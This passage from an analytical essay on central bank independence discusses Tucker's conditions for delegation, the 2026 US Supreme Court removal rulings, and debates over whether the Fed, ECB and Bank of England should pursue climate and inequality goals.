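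American proposals now divide along these lines. The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?* (2026) describes legal scholar Jamie Grischkan's plan for a separate supervisory commission inside the Fed, which is close to Tucker's design. Norbert Michel and Jai Kedia, writing for the Cato Institute, argue that other agencies could take over as the main bank regulators.

### Three American agencies

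In a 2018 piece in Money and Banking, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz applied Tucker's conditions to the Fed, the SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Congress created the CFPB after the 2008 crisis to protect borrowers and users of financial services.

The Fed came out best, though mostly for its monetary policy. Congress has given it several goals without ranking them, but the Fed interpreted them in a way that kept inflation low and steady, which gave outsiders something to check. Its newer tools worried Cecchetti and Schoenholtz more. They wanted a clear rule against lending to firms the Fed knows are insolvent. They also wanted published principles for large bond purchases, with tighter limits on the purchases most likely to shift wealth between groups.

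The Fed can easily change how it interprets its mandate, and it did so in 2020. Tucker called the new framework a "non-regime regime" that even specialists found unclear. Under Warsh the Fed has moved back towards putting inflation first, at least while inflation is above target. But Congress has still not ranked the Fed's goals, so the next chairman can reverse this just as easily.

The SEC was the odd case. For most of its history it mainly made companies disclose information and punished those that broke the rules, which raised no serious commitment problem. Its vague mandate gave it wide discretion. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but the SEC made insider trading an offence decades later. Politicians could at least restrain it through its annual budget, and by convention its chairman resigned when a new president took office. After 2008, however, market regulators took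 on a large role in preventing financial crises, for instance by overseeing the clearing houses through which trades pass. Politicians who enjoy a boom are badly placed to do that work. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz asked whether the United States should split the two kinds of work between agencies, as Britain did in 2012. Tucker would give securities regulators, in their stability role, the same independence and constraints as a central bank.

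By Tucker's standards the CFPB had too much independence. It had a single director and drew its money from the Fed, so Congress did not vote on its budget. Consumer protection was also highly contentious, the agency's tools were new, and legislators had no clear criteria for judging whether its work had succeeded. Tucker wrote in The Regulatory Review that the agency's objectives were too vague and conflicting for its independence to last.

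It has not lasted. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau may request from the Fed by 46 percent, from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That November the Justice Department concluded that the Fed had no "combined earnings" from which the bureau could lawfully take money, as National Law Review's *CFPB Says its Funding Structure is Unconstitutional* (2025) reported. A federal judge disagreed on 30 December and ordered that the funding continue. Ten days later the acting director, who had argued that he could in effect close the bureau, asked the Fed for $145 million, which the Economic Policy Institute noted would keep it open through March.

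Agencies with quite different mandates have lost their protection too, so that may support Tucker's prediction less than it seems to. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss without cause the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) points out that dozens of agencies do similar work, and that many commissions designed to be bipartisan now operate with one or two members from a single party.

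On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her case continues, and upheld the rule that he may dismiss governors only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. The majority based the exception on history, reasoning that the national banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 were also free of presidential control. The exception did not depend on whether an agency has a goal that outsiders can check. In the United States, then, a carefully drafted mandate no longer protects the heads of a new agency with executive powers from dismissal.

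Even so, the ruling gives the Fed a legal reason to keep its work narrow. The majority added in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are closely enough connected to monetary policy and, if not, whether their age protects them. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) lists this among the questions the Court left open.

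### Warsh and Cochrane

Warsh also wants a narrow central bank, but he relies less on legislators to create one. In his 2025 lecture he argued that "Fed independence is chiefly up to the Fed". He thought decades of stable prices had protected the institution, and that politicians might even have overlooked a fair amount of mission creep if prices had stayed stable. Then inflation surged, and the Fed's wider ambitions gave its critics more to attack. He recommends that the Fed adopt some universities' rule of taking no position on social or political issues unless those issues plainly threaten its core mission.

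Tucker also wants officials to restrain themselves, but as a supplement to legal limits, and he places more of the responsibility on the elected legislators who write vague statutes. The two differ over bank supervision as well. Warsh sees no reason to defer to the Fed there, and thinks that its claims of independence in banking matters weaken its claim to independence in monetary policy. Tucker would protect financial stability policy from political control too, provided it has its own committee and a standard of resilience that politicians have approved. If nobody can write such a standard in a form that can be checked, Tucker's conditions would rule out independence in this area, as Warsh does.

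Later events weaken Warsh's claim that the Fed's independence is "chiefly up to the Fed". Four months after the lecture, Trump tried to dismiss Cook over her mortgage applications, which had nothing to do with the Fed's remit, and a statute and the courts kept her in office. Warsh's own Fed was more restrained but still came under political pressure. When it raised interest rates in September 2026, Trump at once demanded lower ones. Warsh could reply that he meant public support over the long run, and a Fed with fewer enemies may well find more defenders.

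John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is stricter than either of them. Cochrane (2020) describes an "iron contract" under which a central bank keeps its freedom as long as it stays within its limited powers. His Chicago Booth Review essay *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, based on an October 2025 talk, starts from the same problem as McCallum, that independent central bankers who share the government's preferences will want inflation just as much as it does. Tucker relies on central bankers' desire for esteem to solve this problem, but Cochrane would rather take away their tools.

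His main example is 2020, when by his account the Fed, without being forced, quickly turned $5 trillion of new government debt into money and held interest rates low for a full year. He expects the temptation to grow because, when a government owes as much as the economy produces in a year, each extra percentage point on the real interest rate adds 1 percent of national income to its deficit. He wants Congress to strengthen the Fed's duty to fight inflation, commit itself to repaying debt without inflation, and openly take responsibility for rare exceptions such as a world war.

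Cochrane and Tucker disagree most sharply about crises. Cochrane would stop the Fed from intervening unless Congress explicitly suspends the rules, because investors who expect a rescue take more risk. Tucker thinks a central bank cannot avoid being the lender of last resort and should not rule out actions it would in fact take. He would limit it to lending to sound firms and have the law provide for winding up the others. Tucker has the stronger argument, since Cochrane accepts that refusing to intervene is unwise once a large crisis has begun, and Congress would presumably suspend the rules then. Cochrane is more persuasive in arguing that banks should fund themselves more safely so that crises are rarer. Yet in *Strategic Review and Beyond* (2020), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, he rejects macroprudential policy as a job for central banks, along with climate and inequality.

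Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, doubts that written limits on central banks can hold. The ECB has a narrow mandate, strong independence and a treaty ban on financing governments, which is roughly what Cochrane and Warsh recommend. In Garicano's view, its independence has eroded anyway, through pressure from government debt, emergency tools that became permanent, and climate policy. He argues that the ECB began by studying how warming affects the economy and ended up treating climate as part of its mandate. The ECB is not quite a fair test of a narrow mandate, because it also has a secondary mandate with a long, unranked list of aims. But emergency tools outlasted their emergencies at both the ECB and the Federal Reserve, so a narrow goal is not enough to limit the tools a central bank uses.

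### Can an agency avoid choosing winners and losers?

The weakest part of Tucker's case is the condition that independent agencies make no big distributional choices. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), the philosopher Peter Dietsch argues that monetary policy now has large effects on who gets what, so taking the condition seriously would mean ending central bank independence.

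The distributional effects are large. Van 't Klooster cites a Bank of England estimate that QE raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by around £3,000 each, and that of the wealthiest by £350,000 on average. The gap shows that the policy was far from neutral, though it does not prove that QE increased rich households' share of wealth, because they owned far more to begin with. Ordinary interest rate policy has losers too, because a central bank brings inflation down partly by letting unemployment rise.

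Tucker's defenders can reply that the condition restricts distributional choices but allows distributional effects. Van 't Klooster himself reads it as letting monetary policy affect distribution as long as the mandate tells officials what to do when they face such a choice. A rate rise hurts borrowers and helps savers, but a bank that raises rates to meet its inflation target is not trying to help savers. One test is whether the bank would have made the same decision if the winners and losers had changed places. Most interest rate decisions pass this test, but keeping rates low to raise employment among particular groups, which is how Warsh understood the Fed's 2020 framework, fails it.

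The reply works less well when a central bank has several ways to reach its target. Two bond-buying programmes might raise inflation by the same amount, but one buys only government bonds while the other also buys company bonds. The second makes borrowing cheaper for large firms that issue bonds and does little for a small firm that relies on bank loans. An inflation target gives no reason to prefer either programme, so officials have to choose who benefits. Van 't Klooster adds that the effects of any policy are uncertain, so officials also choose who bears the risk. Legislators could write more detailed mandates, but constantly revising them would end the agency's independence.

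Tucker would settle as much of this as possible in advance. He wants central banks to use the fewest operations that will do the job. If they may buy private assets at all, he thinks they should buy across as many sectors as possible and select individual assets by formula. The American Interest describes his proposed "Fiscal Carve-Out", a set of rules agreed in calm times about which assets the bank may buy or lend against, when it must consult politicians, and who covers its losses. In a passage of the book that ProMarket reprints, he also calls for a fiscal constitution that would cover how the state tracks the distributional effects of central banks' actions, so that elected governments can respond.

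A formula is not neutral either, as the ECB's early purchases of company bonds showed, but it makes the distributional choice visible and lets legislators make it themselves. Governments can also offset the effects of monetary policy through taxes and benefits, although Tucker's own story of the minister who waits is a good reason to doubt that they will.

Dietsch's conclusion follows only if a large distributional effect implies a large distributional choice. Interest rates can have large effects without giving the central bank much choice over who benefits, but for asset purchases, effect and choice are much more closely linked. An agency with one tool and one target has few opportunities to choose who benefits, while an agency with many tools has to choose even if its target never changes. Cochrane improves on Tucker's emphasis here, because a legislature that wants to keep distributional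 choices with elected politicians has to limit an agency's tools as firmly as its goals.

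## The case that existing mandates already cover climate and inequality

Defenders of central banks' climate work mostly agree that an independent agency should stay within its mandate, but they deny that the ECB or the Fed has exceeded its own. They argue that climate change affects prices and bank losses, so a central bank that ignores it neglects its job. Some add that the usual way of buying company bonds already favours polluters, or that a secondary mandate is binding law. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

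### Climate as a source of inflation and losses

Mark Carney made the best-known early statement of the risk argument in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech to insurers when he was governor of the Bank of England. He described three kinds of financial risk. Physical risk comes from floods and storms that destroy property. Liability risk arises because people who suffer damage may sue the companies they blame, whose insurers then have to pay. Transition risk is the chance that a sudden change in policy or technology may wipe out the value of assets that investors thought were safe. Carney cited an estimate that the world could burn only a fifth to a third of its proven oil, gas and coal reserves if it were to limit warming to 2 degrees, which would make most of those reserves close to worthless without carbon capture.

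The "horizon" in Carney's title is how far ahead officials look. Monetary policymakers look two or three years ahead and financial stability officials about a decade, but the worst climate damage comes later. He warned that by the time climate change clearly threatens financial stability, it may be too late to prevent the damage.

His conclusions were modest. He thought governments should choose climate policy and central banks should make sure the financial system can withstand whatever governments choose. He proposed that industry write a voluntary standard for disclosing companies' emissions and their plans to cut them. He rejected speeding up green investment through capital rules, which set how much loss-absorbing funding banks and insurers must have, because he thought it dangerous to use stability rules for other ends.

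The economist Barry Eichengreen went further in a 2021 article for Project Syndicate. He would reserve monetary policy for controlling inflation but have regulators set stricter capital and liquidity requirements for institutions exposed to climate risk, and he welcomed the fact that this would discourage those institutions from financing polluters. Carney could accept a stricter requirement if the risk of loss justified it, but he could accept less lending to polluters only as a side effect.

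The evidence that climate affects prices has grown since then. In a July speech, *The green transition*, ECB Executive Board member Frank Elderson (2026) cited recent estimates that the heatwave of summer 2025 could add between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points to unprocessed food prices in the euro area within a year. In the climate that scientists expect for the 2060s, an extreme summer could add up to 1.8 points to food prices. Climate policy also affects prices. Lagarde (2026), in *Climate, nature and monetary policy*, estimated that the EU's plan to extend carbon pricing to buildings and road transport would add about 0.2 points to euro area inflation in 2028. A central bank that left these effects out of its forecasts would forecast badly, so the defenders are right on this narrow point.

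But the effects are still small. If unprocessed food makes up about a twentieth of household spending, a rise of 0.7 points in its price adds less than 0.04 points to overall inflation. Lagarde, the ECB's president, noted that extreme weather also reduces output and incomes, which may push inflation down, so even the direction of the effect can be unclear. These figures justify including climate in economic models, but they do not show that price stability requires special green tools.

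For bank supervision, the legal scholars Conti-Brown and Wishnick make a stronger case in *Technocratic Pragmatism, Bureaucratic Expertise, and the Federal Reserve* (2021). The Fed has to watch over the safety of individual banks and of the whole system. If rising seas drove people out of coastal cities, many lenders could suffer property losses at the same time. In 2020 the Fed's general counsel suggested that such effects lie too far in the future for supervisors to act on. Conti-Brown and Wishnick reply that the test under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind much of the Fed's stability work, is whether a risk is material, with no time limit. They also reject the objection that the Fed lacks climate expertise, because it once knew little about cyber risk too and learned over decades of working on it.

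If an effect on prices or bank losses is enough to bring a subject within the mandate, as the risk argument implies, the mandate has no limits. Almost anything can have such an effect, including wars, schools and pensions. Skinner (2021) warns in *Central Bank Activism* that pressing public problems push the Fed to expand its power beyond the text and purpose of its mandates.

Conti-Brown and Wishnick propose limits on what the Fed may do about a subject. It must tie its work to a statutory goal, which can be read broadly, and accept closer scrutiny from Congress when it takes up a new subject. It must also use less coercion where it has less expertise. On climate, the Fed would start with research, move on to its own operations and bank supervision, and turn to regulation or monetary policy last, if at all.

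Conti-Brown and Wishnick give examples of central bankers who went too far. One is Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chairman publicly supported private accounts in Social Security, the American state pension. The Fed may study how pension reform would affect the economy, but it has no special knowledge of how much society should pay to keep old people out of poverty. Conti-Brown and Wishnick say that the details of pension design have no plausible link to the Fed's mandates, but an economist could easily link pensions to saving and interest rates. Their better point is that research and campaigning are different acts, and that a link to the mandate justifies only research.

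Supervisors also need a limit on the rules they impose, and one is to treat equal risks equally. If a supervisor requires more capital against a coal loan because the loan is likely to lose money, it should require the same against a property loan with the same expected loss. A requirement that passes this test is ordinary supervision, even if it reduces coal lending, but a surcharge beyond what the risk justifies is climate policy.

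Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024) go further in *Mandates are Never Narrow*. They argue that a central bank could define price stability in a way that favours a fast energy transition, because energy prices cause much short-term inflation and a world 3 degrees warmer will not have steady 2 percent inflation. Raising interest rates may even be counterproductive if it reduces clean energy investment the most. They suggest a lower rate for refinancing green projects, and note that many European central banks gave export credit similar treatment until the late 1990s.

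Elderson's evidence complicates this proposal. In euro area loan data, rate rises reduce lending less for low-emission firms than for high-emission ones. He agrees that green technology is sensitive to financing costs, because projects such as wind farms need a lot of money up front. But he describes central banks as "policy takers" on climate and considers price stability the most valuable contribution they can make to a green economy.

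### The market neutrality dispute

The ECB at first bought company bonds in proportion to the market. It was following a principle it called market neutrality, which was meant to keep such a large buyer from favouring particular companies. Critics question what the purchases should be proportional to.

Isabel Schnabel, another member of the ECB's Executive Board, supported this argument in *From green neglect to green dominance?* (2021) with research by the economists Papoutsi, Piazzesi and Schneider. They compared the ECB's holdings in 2017 with each sector's share of capital income, which is roughly what a sector earns after paying its employees. Service companies earned more than 60 percent of that income but made up a smaller share of the ECB's holdings, while manufacturers, utilities, carmakers and transport companies were overrepresented. The ECB held more in sectors with higher emissions,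 a pattern the researchers did not find in the economy as a whole. Large firms in polluting industries own a lot of plant and equipment that they can pledge as security, which makes it easier to issue bonds.

The choice of yardstick makes a large difference. Suppose a central bank has €10 billion to spend. Utilities earn 10 percent of the economy's capital income but have issued 30 percent of its bonds, while service firms earn 60 percent of the capital income but have issued 20 percent of the bonds.

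| Yardstick | Spent on utilities | Spent on services |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds outstanding | €3 billion | €2 billion |
| Capital income | €1 billion | €6 billion |

Both yardsticks are mechanical and single out no company, but they favour different sectors. The New Economics Foundation's *Decarbonising is easy* (2020) therefore argued that market neutrality builds a carbon bias into the ECB's purchases.

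The legal dispute is about a treaty clause that binds the ECB to the principle of an open market economy "favouring an efficient allocation of resources". Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's Bundesbank, held that this clause requires market neutrality. Schnabel (2021), in *From market neutrality to market efficiency*, replied that neutrality is not itself a treaty rule and that the ECB already departed from it. For instance, the ECB divides its government bond purchases by each country's share in its capital, regardless of how much debt the country has issued. She added that markets do not allocate resources efficiently when polluters do not pay for the harm they cause, and proposed replacing neutrality with "market efficiency". Lawyers still disagree about neutrality's legal status, and *Legal nature of market neutrality in the euro area's monetary policy* argues that, in one of its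 two meanings, neutrality is the ECB's own definition of the open market principle and therefore has treaty rank.

Critics of market neutrality often combine two complaints that call for different remedies. The more cautious one is that the ECB could lose money as a bondholder. *ECB market neutrality crumbling* (2021), published by the central banking think tank OMFIF, quotes Banque de France governor François Villeroy de Galhau's warning that markets do not measure climate risk well enough and that the ECB is exposed to it. Schnabel is also concerned with externalities, or costs that fall on other people. A coal company, for example, may repay its bonds in full and still do great harm to people who never lent it money.

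If the market underprices the risk of loss, a central bank can adjust its purchases out of ordinary prudence. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) finds a legal basis for this in Article 18.1 of the ECB's statute, which concerns protection against losses. To correct an externality, the bank must also judge how much harm emissions do and whether bond purchases are the right way to make companies pay for it, when governments could use a tax instead. These are political judgements, as opponents argue.

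Schnabel answers that politicians have already made the main judgement through the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. She also cites the economic theory of second best to answer the worry that correcting one market failure might worsen another. When there are many failures, she says, leaving one alone is not optimal either. That is true, but the theory also implies that correcting only one can make matters worse overall, so each measure needs its own evidence.

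The critics of neutrality have a stronger argument when they point out that the old rule was also a choice. A central bank that buys company bonds needs some rule for dividing its purchases, and buying in proportion to bonds outstanding is not inherently fairer than the alternatives. That does not make a greener rule right, and the old one at least let outsiders check the bank's purchases without estimating climate damage or judging companies' plans. The Fed largely avoids the problem because, outside emergency programmes, the law limits its purchases to government and government agency debt.

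### The secondary mandate as a duty

European defenders of climate action have a legal argument that the Fed's defenders lack, because the ECB has a secondary mandate. Schnabel infers from it that if two measures would have the same effect on price stability, the ECB must choose the one that fits EU policy better. She also cites a separate treaty duty to integrate environmental protection into all EU policies, which is Article 11 according to the slides that the ECB (2021) published with her speech. Oxford Law Blogs cautions that some treaty provisions impose duties without giving the ECB a legal basis for action. If Article 11 is one of these, it affects how the ECB uses its existing powers but gives it no new ones.

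De Boer and van 't Klooster (2021), in *The ECB Cannot Ignore its Secondary Mandate*, call the ECB's neglect of this duty illegal. Van 't Klooster and Monnet found that ECB speeches mentioned the secondary mandate only 11 times in the two decades to 2019.

Those who see mission creep can argue that the ECB's twenty years of inaction suggest few people originally expected it to act on climate. Elderson (2021), in *Greening monetary policy*, acknowledged that climate change was not an urgent issue when the mandate was created. But environmental protection was one of the EU's stated objectives, governments ratified the text, and a public body's legal duty does not lapse because the body has ignored it. The text therefore gives the ECB good grounds to consider the environment, though it gives little guidance on how much to do.

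A duty to support policy also leaves open which policy to support. Van 't Klooster and Monnet note that the EU's unranked list of objectives includes even peace and linguistic diversity. In *Secondary objectives of the European Central Bank and economic growth*, Kılıç cites research suggesting that growth and environmental sustainability may conflict, in which case the ECB would have to balance them.

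Suppose two bond-buying programmes would each raise inflation by 0.2 points. One favours low-carbon companies, and the other favours employers in regions with high unemployment. Both support an EU objective, and Schnabel's tie-break rule helps the ECB choose only when one option supports none. Because forecasts are imprecise, the ECB also has considerable freedom to decide when two measures count as tied.

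Schnabel replies that the ECB should follow the priorities politicians have set and has no power to make climate policy of its own. That works when the priorities are clear, but when they conflict, somebody has to rank them, and whether that should be the ECB is a separate dispute. Her position also means that the ECB's support for climate policy under its secondary mandate depends on elected politicians continuing to prioritise it. Lagarde said in May 2026 that the green transition had lost momentum and that some governments were backtracking. If the EU decided that defence or cheap energy mattered more than emissions, the ECB would have to shift its support to be consistent.

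Critics also fear that a bank with green goals will hesitate to fight inflation. Schnabel called this danger "green dominance" and insisted that the ECB must stop buying green bonds when price stability requires it. The ECB did end its company bond purchases as it fought inflation, soon after it introduced the climate criteria. That case is reassuring, but it was not a hard test because the green programme was small and new.

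### Powell's middle position

Jerome Powell, as Fed chairman, accepted part of the risk argument and rejected the rest for the Fed. Powell (2023), in *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"*, told a Swedish central bank symposium in Stockholm that the public reasonably expects supervisors to make banks understand and manage their material risks, including the financial risks of climate change. He called this responsibility narrow but important. But he also said, "We are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker,'" and that the Fed should not use monetary policy or supervision to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation.

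Powell argued that elected politicians should decide climate policy because it has large effects on companies, industries, regions and nations. He also argued that taking on new goals, however worthy, without a clear statutory mandate would weaken the case for the Fed's independence. In a footnote, he noted that the ECB and the Bank of England have wider mandates because of their secondary objectives. His position therefore leaves room for the ECB to do things he thought wrong for the Fed.

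Powell and the Fed's critics disagree less than the slogans suggest. In 2021 Conti-Brown and Wishnick complained that the Fed was avoiding climate change, but they too thought it should hold back on monetary policy and regulation until it knew more. They mainly wanted more research and supervision. By the time of Powell's speech, the Fed had taken a step in that direction by proposing principles for how large banks should manage climate risk. Conti-Brown and Wishnick also wrote that their legal conclusions on climate hardly differed from Skinner's, although she is much more wary of a Fed that experiments.

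Powell's line depends on the purpose of an action, which outsiders cannot see. The Fed could describe a penalty on oil lending as risk management when it really wanted less oil. Treating equal risks equally helps, because anyone with the loss estimates can check whether oil loans face a heavier charge than equally risky loans. But climate losses lie far in the future and the estimates are poor, so this check is least reliable for climate risk, where the temptation to stretch the mandate is greatest.

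### Three different acts on inequality

The case on inequality is harder to judge because "addressing inequality" can mean measuring who gains from monetary policy, trying to change who gains, or reading "maximum employment" broadly, and each has a different legal basis.

Measuring inequality is the easiest activity to defend under existing mandates. Julian Jacobs, an economist at OMFIF, reports that fewer than 1 percent of central bankers' speeches mentioned inequality in 2004 and more than 9 percent did in 2021. Inequality can matter for the job central banks already have. Poorer households tend to spend more of each extra dollar, so the effect of a rate cut may depend on whom it reaches. Jacobs also cites research by Mian, Straub and Sufi which found that rising income inequality played a leading part in the fall of real interest rates in the United States. A central bank that studies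 these effects is trying to understand the economy, and publishing the results lets legislators respond with taxes or benefits.

Jacobs wants central banks to treat inequality as what he calls a consideration, which means taking any increase in it into account when they set policy but keeping equality out of their mandates. But if a bank would choose a different interest rate because of who gains from it, the bank has in practice given equality some weight as a goal. The distinction between a consideration and a goal holds only if the bank uses information about inequality to predict inflation and employment.

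A central bank would need clearer authority to target distribution. Hansen, Lin and Mano found in a model that a central bank could improve welfare by giving a small weight to inequality in consumption, alongside inflation, unemployment and output. This would add a third term, with its own weight, to the loss formula for monetary policy given earlier. A model can show what follows from a particular view of welfare, but it doesn't give a central bank the authority to adopt that view on the public's behalf.

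If told to reduce "inequality", the bank would also have to decide whether inequality of income or of wealth matters more. Low interest rates may reduce income inequality by helping unemployed people find work, but increase wealth inequality by raising the price of shares, which mostly belong to the rich.

The sponsors of the 2021 equity bill thought the Fed already had the necessary powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Fed could use its existing authority to reduce racial gaps and that the bill would require it to do so. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Its failure does not prove that the Fed lacked authority, but the Fed could hardly claim that Congress had asked it to act.

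Congress has given the Fed a distributional goal in one area, access to credit. Eichengreen points to the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires the Fed and other regulators to ensure that low- and moderate-income families have adequate access to credit. He wants the Fed's board to give its regional banks firmer guidance, with explicit attention to racial disparities. The Fed would pursue this goal with regulatory tools, without changing interest rates. Eichengreen also suggests that the European Parliament could instruct the ECB to look after disadvantaged groups' access to credit, but the EU treaty forbids the ECB from taking instructions from other EU institutions.

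A Fed official's campaign over schools in Minnesota shows how measurement can turn into advocacy. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis documented wide gaps in educational achievement in the state. The bank's president, Neel Kashkari, then campaigned to amend the state constitution to give every child a right to a quality public education. Conti-Brown and Wishnick accept the research, because education may affect employment, but consider the campaign well outside the Fed's role. They take no view on the amendment's merits.

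Reading "maximum employment" broadly can mean either of the other two acts. Suppose 90 percent of workers belong to a group with 3.5 percent unemployment and the other 10 percent to a group with 8.5 percent, so the overall rate is 4 percent. If the smaller group's unemployment can fall to 6.5 percent without raising inflation, the economy can sustain an overall rate of 3.8 percent. A central bank that looks only at the average might raise interest rates too soon. Examining the groups separately gives it a better estimate of the goal Congress set.

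Now suppose inflation starts to rise when the smaller group's unemployment reaches 6.5 percent. If the bank keeps rates low anyway because that group is still worse off, it has begun trying to narrow the gap between the groups. The Fed's 2020 wording, "broad-based and inclusive", fits both policies, so it doesn't show whether the Fed changed its goal.

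## The case that elected bodies should decide on wider goals

The ECB and the Fed each interpreted its existing mandate to cover climate or inequality. Some writers think a plausible interpretation is not enough to justify taking on such goals. They do not want to confine central banks to inflation, but they would accept a wider mandate only if elected politicians had openly chosen it. On this view, a legislature may delegate goals that Tucker's conditions would reserve for politicians, provided that it makes the decision itself and can reverse it.

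### Who chooses, and how often

The French economist Jean Pisani-Ferry made this argument in *Central banking's brave new world*, published by Bruegel in early 2021. Central bankers used to accept that only elected politicians should decide who gains and who loses. Pisani-Ferry thought the Fed was crossing that line by presenting a tight labour market as a help to poor and minority workers, and that the ECB would cross another if it favoured green assets. He suspected that self-interest played a part, because inflation had almost vanished and central banks needed another reason for the public to value them. He did not want central banks to ignore inequality or climate change, but he preferred that politicians explicitly amend the banks' missions.

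Pisani-Ferry thought the Fed's new policy was arguably within its mandate, because Congress had told it to pursue employment. The ECB had only a general duty to support EU policies, and he wanted the member states to settle the ECB's aims. But every member state must agree to a treaty change and then ratify it, so he accepted that the ECB was right to experiment in the meantime. This concession weakens his case considerably, because if an agency may experiment whenever its mandate is hard to amend, it has the most freedom where its legislature is weakest.

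The political philosopher Jens van 't Klooster supports green central banking, but he objects mainly to decisions that no legislature authorised. Van 't Klooster and Monnet write that the ECB "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate" in its 2021 strategy review, with little discussion with the EU's political bodies. They also doubt that rewording mandates would solve the problem, because central banks can defeat or ignore the changes. One reform they say a central bank blocked was the 1972 attempt by Willy Brandt's West German government to give the finance ministry a share of control over two new monetary instruments. Their second example is the Fed, which Congress gave an employment goal in 1977 and which a few years later raised interest rates so far that unemployment reached almost 11 percent. This example is weaker than they suggest, because the same law told the Fed to keep prices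 stable, and inflation had passed 10 percent.

Their remedy is to involve elected bodies in interpreting the mandate. The European Parliament would ask the ECB for a detailed assessment of each new programme, comparing its design with the alternatives. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, would spell out and rank the ECB's secondary objectives. These would only be proposals, since the ECB may not take instructions. Van 't Klooster and Monnet also want a European Credit Council, which would have no decision-making power but would gather outside views and give Parliament its own source of expertise. The ECB could still ignore a proposal, but it would have to do so in public and against a stated ranking, giving critics a firmer basis for holding it to account than they have now.

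Leah Downey, a political theorist, objects to any long insulation of central banks from politics. *Political Uncertainty in Central Bank Responses to Climate Change* (DiLeo, 2024) credits her with naming the "broad social consensus" view, which holds that politicians may delegate only where society largely agrees on the goal. Tucker is its best-known defender. In *Our Money*, Downey argues that a legislature keeps its power over money only if it regularly uses that power, a practice she calls iterative governance. For instance, a parliament might have to renew its central bank's powers every few years. Members would then have a reason to learn how monetary policy works, and voters could see who was responsible for it.

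The obvious drawback of regular control is that people may doubt a promise the next parliament can revoke. The inflation example from the start gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If people see a one in five chance that politicians will take back control and create a burst of inflation, they expect inflation of 0.14 points. Society's average loss is then 2.14, compared with 2 if the promise is certain and 3 if nobody believes it, so the country keeps about six-sevenths of the benefit of commitment. If the chance is one in two, the loss is 2.4 and the country keeps three-fifths of the benefit.

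This small model leaves out a lot, including what investors would charge for thirty-year loans if they expected repeated reversals. Still, it suggests that commitment is a matter of degree. What legislators revise also matters, because a parliament can reconsider whether its central bank should support housing policy without changing the inflation target.

### Britain's net zero letter

British law makes political direction of this kind routine. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires ministers to set out the economic policy that the Bank must support in a yearly remit letter, so they can change the Bank's secondary mandate without a new law. They must lay the letter before Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on it.

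In November 2020, a year before Britain hosted the COP26 climate summit, more than 125 economists asked the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, to change the Bank of England's mandate. The New Economics Foundation's *Bank of England needs more powers to decarbonise economy, say experts* (2020) reproduces their letter. According to DiLeo, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also wanted political backing and explicitly sought a mention of climate in the remit letters so that the Bank could adopt climate policies that affect who gets credit.

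Chancellor Rishi Sunak added a climate goal to the Bank of England's remit in March 2021. The Bank had to support the government's economic policy, which now included growth consistent with a transition to net zero greenhouse gas emissions. The 2 percent inflation target did not change and still came first.

The most visible result was in the Bank's company bonds, of which it held about £20 billion from its QE programme, alongside £875 billion of government bonds. In November 2021 it set out to tilt the company bonds towards firms with better climate records and to cut the carbon intensity of the holdings by a quarter by 2025. Three months later the Bank's rate-setters, by then fighting inflation, decided to sell all the company bonds. They finished in June 2023. Jackson and Bailey (2023), in *Facilitating the transition to net zero and institutional change in the Bank*, used documents and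 seven interviews to study how people inside the British state saw the remit. They suggest that such an instruction may prompt or legitimise a rethink of the Bank's practices. The instruction may therefore have helped the Bank as much by permitting change as by requiring it.

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, attacked its new net zero instruction in a letter to the Financial Times in June 2021. He warned that pushing central banks into political areas such as climate would weaken their independence in practice and make them slow to respond to rising inflation. Inflation surged soon afterwards and the Bank responded late, but the instruction is unlikely to explain the delay. The Bank raised interest rates in December 2021, three months before the Fed, which had no climate instruction.

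The economic historian Skidelsky (2021), in *Should Central Banks Have a Green Mandate?*, thought King should have worried less about the Bank's reputation for fighting inflation and more about who was responsible for economic policy. In his account, central bankers control how much money there is, and elected governments decide through the budget where it goes. A central bank that buys a hydroelectric company's bonds but refuses an oil company's is deciding where money goes, and voters cannot hold it to account for that decision. He credited Sunak with acting openly. By contrast, he argued, central banks after 2008 had used QE to rescue the economy while claiming only to steer inflation, and nobody had changed their mandates.

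In the same year, a House of Lords committee reporting on QE warned that the new remit could force the Bank into politics. In November 2023 the committee published a wider review of the Bank's 25 years of independence. It concluded that the Bank's growing remit could distract it from inflation and financial stability, and asked the Treasury to prune the remit. It also criticised groupthink and the Bank's economic models, and recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

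Lord Bridges, the committee's chairman, told the Lords in 2024 that independence means keeping politicians out of day-to-day decisions and does not excuse the Bank from answering to Parliament, according to Lastra, who advised the committee. A five-year review would come close to the regular control that Downey wants, although Parliament would examine the Bank's powers without having to renew them.

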